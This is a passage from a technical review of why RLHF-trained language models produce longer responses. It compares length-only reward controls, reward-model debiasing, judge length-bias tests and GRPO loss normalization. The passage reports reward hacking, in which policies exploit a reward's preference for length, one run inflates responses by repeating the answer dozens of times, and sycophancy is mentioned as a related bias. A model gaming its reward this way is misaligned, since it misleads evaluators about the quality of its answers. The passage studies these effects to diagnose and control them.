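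The judges may themselves prefer long answers, so Singhal and colleagues put more weight on their other measures. The table shows that the judge doesn't always pick the longer response, since the longest of eight samples loses on WebGPT. But the judge could still overrate length when the text is coherent. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) also reports mixed evidence. Direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, lengthened responses by 110 tokens and PPO by 75, yet PPO performed better. The paper still suggests that length explains part of the gain both methods showed when GPT-4 judged the responses.

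Singhal and colleagues also tuned the target length L, choosing values that "allowed desired length increases without becoming too long". That judgement puts human knowledge about good answers into a reward that is supposed to depend only on length. They don't say how they decided what was too long. If they looked at win rates on the test prompts, the length-only arm benefited from information that a token count can't provide.

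The two versions of the paper give different targets for Stack, 200 tokens in the first and 250 in the second. The lengths and win rates are identical in both, so one of the targets is probably a mistake. With L = 200, the SFT model's average of 203 was already on target, and growth to 252 would have gone against the reward, which would point to the optimizer. With L = 250, the reward explains the growth. The later target is more likely to be correct, but anyone who builds on the Stack result should check it in the released code.

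The standard run and the length-only run also use the same optimizer. If PPO in TRL lengthens responses whatever the reward, it does so in both runs, and comparing them won't reveal the effect. This is a real concern, because Fatemi and colleagues saw PPO lengthen responses when every response received the same reward. Another run by Singhal and colleagues reduces the concern a little for their own setup. They trained a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3 within a batch), and PPO on that reward did not lengthen responses. Any tendency of the optimizer to lengthen responses was too weak to overcome a reward that mildly favored short ones.

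Identical settings don't guarantee equally strong optimization. On WebGPT, the learned reward rose from −0.45 to 0.25 during standard PPO, a gain of 0.70. The length-only reward can rise by at most 0.36 from its value at the SFT model's average length. The same λ of 0.04 therefore restrains the length-only policy about twice as tightly, relative to the possible gain in reward.

Finally, the models are old and small. Singhal and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate than their 7-billion-parameter one, but reward models have changed since. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines three 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Allen Institute for AI and Skywork, which their developers trained to have no length bias. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports average response lengths on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, after training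 with a learned reward on different prompts. The base model averaged 668 tokens. The average fell to 400 after training on mathematics prompts, 528 on web prompts and 665 on a mixture of mathematics and chat prompts, and rose to 729 on chat prompts alone. A length-only control with a target above the starting length would imitate only the last of these runs.

### Replications and near relatives

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no direct replication of the length-only run. The closest experiments all combine length with something else.

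*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, on a reward equal to the length of a correct response divided by the maximum length. A second run used one minus that fraction, which gave shorter correct responses a higher reward. Response length changed a great deal in both directions, but accuracy changed little. Both rewards required a correct answer, so this is not a length-only control. Still, it suggests that rewarding length improves accuracy much less than it improves a judge's preference for the responses.

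*ToolRL* (2025) added a length term to rewards for format and correctness when training models to call software tools. The term grew with the length of the reasoning, towards a target of 512 tokens. Responses lengthened, most clearly in the Qwen2.5 models, but the longer reasoning did not always help. Raising the target during training made length grow more steadily. Because the length term was again combined with other rewards, neither experiment shows how much a reward for length alone would have lengthened responses.

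The closest result to length-only training that includes human judgments comes from supervised fine-tuning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on only the 1,000 examples with the longest responses in Alpaca-52k, a dataset of 52,000 instructions. GPT-4 preferred this model's responses in 46.3% of comparisons with a model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 curated examples, and preferred the LIMA model's in 28.3%. The two models wrote responses of similar length, so a preference for longer responses can't explain the gap. The researchers also had people make 425 comparisons with a model trained on all 52,000 examples and told them to disregard length. The model trained on the longest responses won 71.0% of these.

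This fits Singhal and colleagues' explanation for WebGPT. Selecting long examples from a set of sensible ones also selects detailed ones, much as a KL penalty may keep a policy rewarded for length within sensible text. It doesn't confirm the explanation, because the experiment didn't use reinforcement learning and the long examples also differ from the rest in content.

### Building the control today

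The target length L should come from the run under test, without reference to win rates. A sensible default is the mean length that the learned-reward policy reached on the fixed prompt set. A single L gives a yes-or-no question and an essay the same target, so it is better to set one for each prompt, for example 1.3 times the SFT model's average length on it. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests a method with a similar adjustment, in which the length penalty compares each correct response's length with the mean and standard deviation for correct responses to the same prompt.

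The shape of the length reward also matters. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes three length terms in a reward for a reasoning model. Rewarding the shortest reasoning drove its length to zero. A ramp with a penalty on both sides of a target cut reasoning by 60% but lowered the AIME score by more than 25 points. The team kept a one-sided penalty. Singhal and colleagues' formula is two-sided, so it will shorten a model's responses if they already exceed L. A one-sided reward, min(len/L, 1), avoids that but gives a policy no reason to stop after L tokens, so the share of responses that end with a stop token needs monitoring.

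The length-only policy and the learned-reward policy should end at about the same mean length. Otherwise length confounds the comparison, as it did in WebGPT (118 tokens against 230). One training run is unlikely to match the length, but training the length-only policy at three values of L gives a curve of win rate against length, which can be used to check whether the learned-reward policy lies above it. *ODIN* (2024) similarly recommends comparing training configurations by the trade-off between judge score and length as the settings vary. The length cap should be the same in training and evaluation, and high enough that few responses reach it.

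The KL divergence from the SFT model needs the same care, because runs with the same λ can end up at different divergences. In the selection baseline, picking the longest of n samples multiplies the probability of a response whose length has percentile rank F by at most about nFⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor gives a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 nats for eight samples and 3.2 for 64. An experimenter who logs the trained policy's KL divergence can choose n to match it, rather than use the original paper's eight.

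Newer judges may favor long responses less than the 2023 panel did. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, but warns against generalizing from a single rubric and a single way of varying length. It is safer to measure the bias on responses like those in the experiment.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests for length bias with two kinds of response pair. In 50 expansion pairs, the longer response adds elaboration but no new facts, so a judge that attends to quality should be indifferent or prefer the original. In 25 truncation pairs, the shorter response is the longer one cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one is better. A judge that prefers the longer response in both kinds of pair is biased toward length, while one that prefers it only in the truncation pairs is responding to completeness. Claude came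 closest to the second pattern, with an expansion bias of −0.12 and the right choice in 96% of truncation pairs.

Where correct labels exist, *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures a judge's length bias as its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is right. A judge that scores 90% on the first group and 70% on the second has a length bias of +0.20. Pairs where the shorter answer is right may be harder, which would inflate the figure.

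Expansion can also correct this control directly. Another model pads the SFT responses to the trained policy's length without adding facts, and the judge compares them with the originals. If the padded responses win 54% of the comparisons, the judge's preference for longer responses is enough to explain four points of any policy's gain at that length. Rescoring the same responses with a second judge, as *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) does, is also worthwhile because it requires no training.

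The learned reward and the length reward should get the same number of training steps, samples and tuning attempts. If the team tried twelve settings for the learned reward and one for the length reward, the learned reward may win only because it was tuned more. The experiment needs modest compute at the scale Singhal and colleagues used. One PPO run took them about 32 GPU hours, and training a reward model took another 2 to 12. Running standard PPO, length-only PPO and length-only PPO without the KL penalty with five seeds each makes 15 runs, or about 480 GPU hours per dataset before any tuning.

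On problems with checkable answers, accuracy can replace the judge, so any preference the judge has for length no longer affects the scores. The longest-of-eight baseline may then score below the SFT model. Fatemi and colleagues found that incorrect responses are longer on average, and if that also holds among responses to the same problem, the longest one will tend to be wrong.

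## Taking the length preference out of the reward

The length-only run shows what a policy can gain from length alone. The opposite experiment keeps the learned reward but removes or weakens its preference for length, and leaves the optimizer unchanged. If responses stop growing, the growth depended on that preference. If they keep growing, the optimizer may be responsible, or more of the preference may remain than the experimenter thinks. Most of the work in this control is therefore checking that the preference is gone.

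### Changing the preference data

Singhal and colleagues first measured how well length alone predicts the preference labels. Always choosing the longer response matches the label 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Their standard reward models, trained on those labels, reached 61.5%, 70% and 80%, so on WebGPT the reward model was less than six points more accurate than the length rule.

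The reward models had a much stronger length preference than the labels. To measure the models' preference, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, correlated score with length among the eight, and averaged over prompts. The correlations were 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. To explain the gap, they tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several epochs. It stayed nearly undecided on most pairs. When it made a strong prediction, right or wrong, it mostly picked the longer response. It seems to have learned to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs.

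They then trained reward models on altered data and ran the same PPO on each.

- Length balancing sorts the pairs by the difference in length between the preferred and the rejected response, in steps of 10 tokens, and drops pairs until the longer response wins as often as it loses at each step.
- Random pairing adds 25% more pairs, in which a response to the right prompt beats a response taken from a different prompt. This teaches relevance and does not target length.
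- Low-confidence filtering keeps roughly the half of the pairs on which the first reward model was least sure.

Each cell gives the reward–length correlation, the mean response length after PPO, and the win rate over standard PPO.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (SFT model) | –, 100, 42% | –, 203, 42% | –, 59, 37% |
| Standard | 0.72, 230, 50% | 0.55, 257, 50% | 0.67, 94, 50% |
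| Length-balanced | −0.13, no result | −0.09, 148, 57% | 0.62, 82, 44% |
| Random pairing | 0.35, 139, 49% | 0.37, 256, 58% | 0.43, 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs | 0.67, 141, 44% | 0.31, 244, 44% | 0.57, 97, 50% |

Balancing on Stack gave the clearest result. Without the length preference, responses ended 55 tokens shorter than the SFT model's, and the policy still beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. Growth on Stack therefore depended on the reward's length preference, and quality could improve without longer responses. By the definition used here, reward-driven growth was 257 − 148 = 109 tokens, about twice the 54 tokens that standard PPO added. The win rate may overstate the balanced policy's quality, because the evaluation cap cut off nearly all the standard policy's responses and a judge could prefer a finished answer of 148 tokens for that reason alone.

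On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right on only 52.6% of pairs, barely better than chance, which left almost nothing to optimize. The paper gives no PPO result for this model, so it doesn't test whether the length preference is necessary on the dataset where length seems to matter most. On RLCD, balancing the labels barely changed the reward model, whose correlation with length stayed at 0.62. Balancing stops length from predicting which response wins in the training pairs, but a model that has learned to reward detail will still score longer responses higher if they contain more of it.

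The correlation between reward and length is also a poor guide to how much responses will grow. On WebGPT, low-confidence filtering lowered the correlation only from 0.72 to 0.67, yet growth fell from 130 tokens to 41. On RLCD, random pairing lowered it to 0.43, but responses got longer than under the standard reward. One reason is that the update depends on covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the spreads of the rewards and the lengths. A reward model with a weaker correlation but more widely spread scores can therefore lengthen responses just as much.

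Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, removed the preference differently. They trained two networks together, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 560 million, so that their combined output fit the labels. The small network's size and the random noise added to its inputs kept it from learning much beyond simple patterns such as length. They then discarded it and ran PPO with the large network as the reward model. On a set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, responses averaged 513 tokens from the starting SFT model, 689 after ordinary PPO, and 586 after PPO with the debiased reward. Across three starting models and two test sets, the debiased reward eliminated 51% to 70% of the growth in length.

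The reward may still have caused some of the remaining growth, because the debiased reward models still tended to score longer responses higher. For the model above, debiasing only reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.18 to 0.15. People preferred the debiased policy to the ordinary one with a win rate of 57%, counting ties as half, so some of the remaining length may also have been useful.

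### Changing PPO instead

Singhal and colleagues also kept the standard reward model and altered the PPO stage. They raised the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12. They rescaled the rewards by a running mean and standard deviation. They replaced responses more than 24 tokens longer than the SFT model's average with others from the batch. They also added a length term, (1 − len/N)σ, to the reward, where N is the SFT model's average length and σ is a running standard deviation of the rewards. Each cell gives mean length and win rate over standard PPO.

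| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (standard PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| KL coefficient 0.12 | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Long responses dropped | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |

A run "failed" if its reward did not rise during training. In every run that worked, the final responses were longer than the SFT model's, and Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward models were the main source of the length bias.

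That conclusion may well be right for their setup, but this table is weak evidence for it. None of the four changes affects how the loss sums over tokens or divides by their number, so if that arithmetic made responses longer, it would have done so in every row. The length penalty and the scaling act on the reward, so they do not vary the optimizer.

The KL coefficient is part of the optimizer, and tripling it on WebGPT cut length growth from 130 tokens to 20. When Shen and colleagues trained a model to summarize posts, its summaries averaged 51 tokens with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and 220 with none. By definition, these differences are optimizer-driven growth. But we can't tell from them whether the penalty was holding back the reward's preference for length or a push from the loss, because restraining the whole policy reduces both.

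### Removing the preference in doses

Comparing one ordinary reward model with one debiased model can't isolate the effect of length preference, even with more seeds, because the two networks also differ in accuracy and in the spread of their scores. A series of runs that changes only the strength of the correction is more informative. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a series in *Unlocking the Critic*, although their aim was to train without labels.

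In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was trained with ordinary PPO on mathematics problems, and its value network learned to predict whether a response would be correct. The value network was then frozen, and its score at the last token was used as the only reward for further PPO. This reward gave higher scores to short responses, the reverse of the usual bias. The average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth of responses to 0.13 for those at the length cap. Most of this drop reflected accuracy, which fell from 0.92 to 0.14 over the same range. However, among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length still had a correlation of −0.43.

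The correction was a curve fitted to deviations in score across ten length bands. Each band's deviation was the mean of two differences, one between the average score of its correct responses and the average for all correct responses, and the other calculated the same way for incorrect responses. Subtracting the curve from the score favours longer responses. Of the four runs, one applied no correction, two applied different fractions of it, and one applied all of it. The dose in the table is the spread of the correction within a group of eight responses, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and incorrect responses. Accuracy is on AIME 2026, where the starting policy scored 21.2%.

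| Dose | Steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The starting policy, problems, cap and optimizer settings were the same in all four runs. The changes in response length followed the order of the doses and included both a 35% fall and a 34% rise. An optimizer effect that did not depend on the reward would shift all four results by about the same amount, so it could not explain that difference. The series therefore shows that the reward's length preference changed response length in this setup.

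The order of the points does not rule out a contribution from the optimizer, because a constant push from the loss would raise every point and leave the order intact. Detecting that push would require knowing the dose at which the reward is neutral to length and measuring the change in length there. Interpolation puts zero change at a dose of about 20%, but there is no independent evidence that the reward is neutral at that dose. Ordinary PPO with correct labels, from the same starting policy, kept length flat, which suggests that any constant push was small. However, that reward would also favor shorter responses if wrong answers tend to be longer.

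The numbers also need some caution because there was only one run per dose. The runs with higher doses lasted longer and had more time to drift, which could explain any of the differences between doses except the change of direction. The run at 56% ended with 97% of its responses at the cap of 5,120 tokens. Its responses started near 3,800 tokens, so the cap kept them from growing by much more than 34%, and the true effect of that dose may be larger.

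Li and colleagues repeated the 56% run with a different optimizer, which used a group-mean baseline in place of the value network. Length still rose, by 33.4%, but responses reached the cap sooner, with more than 90% hitting it from step 150 on, compared with step 231 in the original.

### Why full debiasing can overshoot

The strongest correction did not make length neutral. It made responses longer. The reason is that length and correctness are mixed, which a simple model shows. Suppose the score is S = aC + bL, where C is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, L is length, and b is the bias to remove. Suppose also that the share of correct responses falls with length as c − dL. Across all responses, the score then changes with length at the rate b − ad. If the experimenter subtracts that whole trend, what remains is

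$$S - (b - ad)L = aC + adL$$

so every extra token now earns ad whether or not the answer is right. The correction has removed the bias b and added a new one. Where longer responses are better, as may be true of open-ended questions, d is negative and the same mistake leaves a penalty on length.

Li and colleagues avoided this version of the problem by fitting separate curves for correct and incorrect responses, but they then averaged the two, which brought back a milder form. Scores fell with length by about 0.31 among correct responses and 0.20 among incorrect ones. Subtracting the average, roughly 0.26, leaves a small preference for brevity among correct responses and for length among incorrect ones. With the curve they used in their final method, the remaining correlations between score and length were −0.26 among correct responses and +0.22 among incorrect ones, so on a problem that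 the policy keeps getting wrong, longer responses tend to score higher.

The extra tokens in the 56% run were mostly useless. By the end, the answer appeared an average of 68 times per response, up from 1.8, and accuracy was lower than at the start.

In their final method, Li and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the corrected score passed a threshold and 0 otherwise. The dose was 91%, higher than in any of the four runs, yet length stayed within 13% of its starting value for more than 300 steps. Once a response has passed the threshold, making it longer does not increase the reward. A dose is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the form of the reward.

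### Neutral on pooled data, biased within a prompt

This control most often fails because researchers test the reward's neutrality to length on the wrong set of responses.

| Prompt | Length | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 2.0 |
| A | 200 | 3.0 |
| B | 300 | 1.5 |
| B | 400 | 2.5 |

The correlation between length and reward across all four responses is exactly 0, but on each prompt the longer response earns one point more. Training on this reward would lengthen responses, because the policy's update depends on differences between responses to the same prompt. A researcher who had checked only the pooled correlation would probably blame the optimizer.

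A pooled check can also wrongly reject a reward that has no length preference within any problem, as it would have in the earlier example of an easy and a hard problem.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this failure in a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. They tested it on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, all four of the most recent reward models ended with a negative correlation, and for three of them it was larger in magnitude than before the correction. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, all five ended with a positive correlation, and for the four recent models it was stronger than before.

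The covariance between length and score is the sum of a part within prompts and a part between prompts, which may explain the opposite signs. Forcing the pooled total to zero makes the two parts equal and opposite. If AlpacaEval prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, the part between prompts is positive, so the part within prompts has to turn negative. On mathematics, hard problems get long solutions and low scores, which would make the part between prompts negative and turn the part within prompts positive.

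Best-of-N selection can reveal a remaining length preference before any training, with little compute. The experimenter samples N responses per prompt from the policy, picks the one with the highest corrected reward, and compares its length with the group's average. If the picks tend to be longer, the reward still favours length among the kinds of responses the optimizer will train on. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this test or a short reinforcement learning run, with at least two different starting policies, because a correction that is neutral to length on one policy's responses may not be on another's. The test should also be repeated on later checkpoints, since the policy's responses change during training.

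A "neutral" reward can mean two things, and each needs a different correction. It can mean that longer responses don't score higher than shorter ones of equal quality. Training on such a reward will still lengthen responses if longer ones are better. It can also mean that reward and length have zero covariance within each prompt, including any covariance that quality explains. Testing whether the reward or the optimizer causes the growth requires this second kind of reward, though it may be worse for training a useful model.

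### When the pressure moves to another feature

A length penalty can shorten responses but also change other behavior. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a learned reward minus a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens, with four seeds for each λ. Average length fell from 204 tokens at λ = 0 to 188 at λ = 4 and 170 at λ = 8. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce a short factual answer, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The 41% figure has a wide confidence interval, from 29% to 52%. Without the penalty, TriviaQA accuracy and stated confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so ordinary GRPO does not explain the change.

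They call this reward bias substitution, and they prove that no score computed on a fixed evaluation set can detect it in general, even if the true reward is known. In their construction, the learned reward is the sum of three features: length, another surface feature, and true quality. When they subtract length, the trained policy's average changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{surface}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\Sigma_{13}}{\beta}$$

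where Σ₁₂ and Σ₁₃ are the covariances of length with the other two features in the starting policy's responses, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Neither covariance appears in the fixed evaluation set. The same correction can therefore help one policy and harm another.

Two runs that seem to differ only in the reward's length preference may also teach the model different things, which would make it harder to tell why responses grow longer. Lamparth and colleagues suggest logging confidence and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, alongside length. Length and sycophancy may be linked. Across eight models, responses that sided with a poster whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. In the GRPO runs, however, the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

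With a group-mean baseline, a length term attached to some responses also shifts the group's average reward, and with it the advantage of every other response. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* measured how often this flips the sign of an advantage, so that training discourages a response it would otherwise have encouraged, or the reverse. Applying one published length-control method to stored groups of responses reversed 11.73% of the signs when the reward was a graded score, and 0.30% when the researchers had converted the same scores to two values.

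### Running the control

The reward's length preference is measurable before training. Sample 16 responses per prompt from the starting policy and compute the slope of reward on length within prompts,

$$g = \frac{\sum (R - \bar{R}_q)(L - \bar{L}_q)}{\sum (L - \bar{L}_q)^2}$$

where the bars are averages for the prompt q and the sums run over all responses. Then train on R − c·g·L for several values of c, such as 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At c = 1 the covariance within prompts is zero for the starting policy. At 1.5 the reward should shorten responses if it had been lengthening them.

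The spread of the rewards has to stay constant as c changes. Halving the reward has the same effect on a KL-regularized policy as doubling the KL coefficient, and that alone could shorten responses. GRPO keeps the spread constant within each group by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but PPO needs explicit rescaling.

Another way to build a neutral reward model is to train it on counterfactual pairs. The experimenter has another model pad a response without adding any facts, and trains the reward model on the two versions as a tie. For a tie, the Bradley–Terry loss is −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), where d is the difference in scores and σ is the logistic function. This loss is lowest at d = 0, so the reward model learns to give both versions the same score. Adding pairs in which the shorter version lacks something the prompt asked for, and the complete one wins, teaches the model to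 still reward useful length. The reward model may learn to recognize the style of the padding and keep its preference for ordinary long responses, so it still has to pass the best-of-N test on the policy's own samples.

The slope g should be remeasured on fresh samples about every hundred training steps. If length keeps rising at c = 1 and g has moved away from zero, the correction no longer removes the reward's length preference, and the run gives no evidence about the optimizer. If length keeps rising while g stays near zero, the next step is to hold the reward fixed and change the loss.

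## Changing how the loss is normalized while the reward stays fixed

If responses keep growing under a reward that no longer favours length, the next thing to vary is the loss. The simplest part to change is the divisor, the number by which the code divides a response's summed token terms. The rewards stay the same, so any resulting change in length is optimizer-driven by the definition used here.

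Two groups stopped dividing the loss by response length and got opposite results. Responses became shorter for Liu, Chen and colleagues and longer for Liu, Yin and colleagues. Both results can be right, and a short calculation shows when to expect each.

### Three divisors and one group of responses

- Per-response normalization, GRPO's original rule, divides each response's sum by its own length |o_i|, then averages over the G responses in the group.
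- Token-level normalization divides the sum over the whole group by the group's total number of tokens N. DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization), a variant of GRPO, does this.
- A constant divisor divides every response's sum by the same fixed number M, then averages over the group. Dr. GRPO, the variant that Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed, does this, with M set to the length cap, for example.

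Suppose a policy answers one prompt four times. One response is correct and has 200 tokens. The other three are wrong and have 200, 2,000 and 2,000 tokens. The mean reward is 0.25, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (GRPO would also divide all four by their standard deviation.) Each token's weight in the update is A/(G|o|) under per-response normalization, A/N under token-level normalization and A/(GM) under a constant divisor. Here are the weights in millionths, with M = 4,000:

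| Response | Per-response | Token-level | Constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, 200 tokens | 937.5 | 170.5 | 46.9 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −312.5 | −56.8 | −15.6 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens (two) | −31.3 | −56.8 | −15.6 |

Per-response normalization gives a token in the short wrong answer ten times the weight of a token in a long one. Each of the other two rules gives every token in the wrong answers the same weight, and that weight is about 3.6 times larger under one rule than under the other.

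Token-level normalization and a constant divisor weight tokens differently when prompts differ in total response length. If one prompt's responses total 4,400 tokens and another's total 44,000, token-level normalization gives each token in the second group a tenth of the weight of a token in the first, while a constant divisor gives them equal weight. Some code counts tokens over the whole batch instead of one prompt's group of responses. The divisor is then the same for every prompt in a step and changes only between steps.

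### What dividing by length does to the gradient

At the first update on a batch, the current policy is still the old policy. Every ratio ρ equals 1, so the clip has no effect, and the gradient of ρ is the gradient of the token's log-probability. Without a KL penalty, one response's contribution to GRPO's gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta L_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t}) = \frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

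Dividing the loss by response length |o| gives an ordinary policy gradient with A/|o| in place of the advantage A. This is exact for the first update on each batch. On later passes over the same batch, the probability ratios move away from 1 and clipping starts to remove terms.

Suppose a policy is right 25% of the time and writes either 200 or 2,000 tokens. Dividing by response length gives each token of a wrong answer a weight of −0.25/200 = −0.00125 if the answer is short and −0.25/2,000 = −0.000125 if it is long. For a right answer, the weights are 0.75/200 = 0.00375 and 0.75/2,000 = 0.000375. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued from this difference that GRPO is biased toward shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones.

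Fatemi and colleagues object that the numerator also grows with length, because a longer response has more terms in its sum. They are right about the value of the loss, since a response of any length contributes exactly its advantage when every ratio is 1. But each token's weight in the gradient still falls with length. Suppose the opening token decides whether the policy writes 200 tokens or 2,000. In the longer response, that token supplies one term with weight A/2,000, and the other 1,999 terms concern later choices. Fatemi and colleagues prove a theorem about nearly this case. If two correct responses have equally likely opening tokens and neither ratio has reached the clip, the shorter response generally gets the stronger reinforcement. So they reject the argument of Liu, Chen and colleagues but also conclude that the loss favors shorter correct responses.

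Another of their theorems is that when a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its stop token reduces GRPO's loss. This would also be true with a token-level or constant divisor, so the theorem can't explain a difference between the divisors.

### When the push on length is zero

The size of these terms alone does not show which way average length will move. In the example, short responses are right a quarter of the time, so their average term is 0.25 × 0.00375 − 0.75 × 0.00125 = 0. Long responses also average 0. If the policy can only choose between short and long responses, and both are equally accurate, dividing by length does not push it toward either.

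Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives the general form. With a baseline b that the update treats as fixed, the average gradient for a prompt is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{R}{|o|}\right] - b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\right]$$

The first term raises reward per token, which favours short correct responses. The second lowers the average of 1/|o|, which favours long responses, whether correct or incorrect. The two effects cancel exactly in the example.

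The change in length also follows from the idealized update used earlier, which multiplies each response's probability by 1 + η times its advantage. With L for length and a baseline equal to the prompt's average reward, the first-order changes in average length are

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{\eta}{M}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, L)\ \ \text{(constant)}, \qquad \Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L] = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}[L]\;\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(R, \tfrac{1}{L}\right)\ \ \text{(per-response)}$$

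Both covariances are computed within one prompt. The right-hand formula comes from replacing the advantage with A/L and using the fact that advantages average 0.

The two covariances usually have the same sign, but they can have opposite signs. The table shows the result of one idealized step with η = 100 on a policy with 25% accuracy, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. The constant divisor is the policy's mean length before the step.

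| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Mean length at start | After a step, constant divisor | After a step, per-response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| half 200, half 2,000 | half 200, half 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| all 1,000 | half 200, half 2,000 | 1,075 | 1,073 | 1,111 |
| half 200, half 2,000 | all 1,000 | 1,025 | 1,027 | 992 |

When only wrong answers vary in length, dividing each response's loss by its length makes responses longer, even though the reward slightly favours short ones. Some of the short wrong answers disappear, and the long wrong answers become more common despite their negative advantage. When only correct answers vary in length, the same division makes responses shorter, even though the reward slightly favours long ones.

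In the top row, average length stays at 1,100 tokens, but the average for correct responses falls to 974 and the average for wrong ones rises to 1,154. This can happen only if the policy can treat short wrong answers differently from short right ones, for instance because a hasty guess looks different from a short derivation. After the step, short responses are right more often than long ones, so the next step reduces the overall average to about 1,090.

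Whether dividing the loss by response length makes responses longer therefore depends on the policy and the set of problems, not just the loss. A large gap in length between correct and wrong answers isn't enough to tell. Schwab proves that if all correct responses had one length and all wrong responses another, division would only rescale the gradient. The gradient's direction changes only when lengths vary among the correct responses or among the wrong ones.

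The idealized update assumes that the policy can adjust each response's probability separately. A real network shares parameters across responses, so the two covariances give a prediction to check against a training run. The experimenter can compute both covariances from the same stored samples, without any training.

### Training only on correct or only on incorrect responses

An experimenter can test this mechanism more directly by training one run on only the terms with positive advantages and another on only those with negative advantages. Both runs still compute the baseline from the whole group.

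With a constant divisor and a 0/1 reward, the positive terms from correct responses and the negative terms from incorrect ones push the model in the same direction on average. The positive terms add up to (1 − p) times the gradient of the accuracy p, and the negative terms add up to p times the same gradient. At 25% accuracy, the correct responses contribute three times as much as the incorrect ones.

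With per-response normalization, one step on only the correct responses in the table's top row lowers the mean length from 1,100 to 1,064, and one step on only the incorrect responses raises it to 1,140. With a constant divisor, the mean stays at 1,100 in both cases. If length in real runs moves in opposite directions under per-response normalization but in the same direction under a constant divisor, then the weighting by length is affecting response length.

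These runs are diagnostic and will not produce good models. Training on incorrect responses alone only makes sampled text less likely, and with finite samples the lost probability may shift to garbled text or to responses that never stop, so the share of responses ending in a stop token matters more than usual here. The runs should be short, since the argument only concerns the first few steps, before the policy's responses have changed much. The experimenter should also match the gradient norm between the halves, or the half with the larger gradient will change length more for that reason alone.

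### GRPO against Dr. GRPO

In the best-known comparison, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition mathematics questions, with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. Length rose with the reward under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO it kept rising after the reward's gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this later growth. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's incorrect responses were also much shorter than GRPO's. With Llama-3.2-3B, after further pretraining on mathematics, GRPO increased both accuracy and length, and Dr. GRPO again limited the increase in length.

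The shorter incorrect responses are what the identity predicts. But length also rose under Dr. GRPO, so dividing by length was not the only source of growth in these runs. The length curves show no spread between seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap would remain if the runs were repeated.

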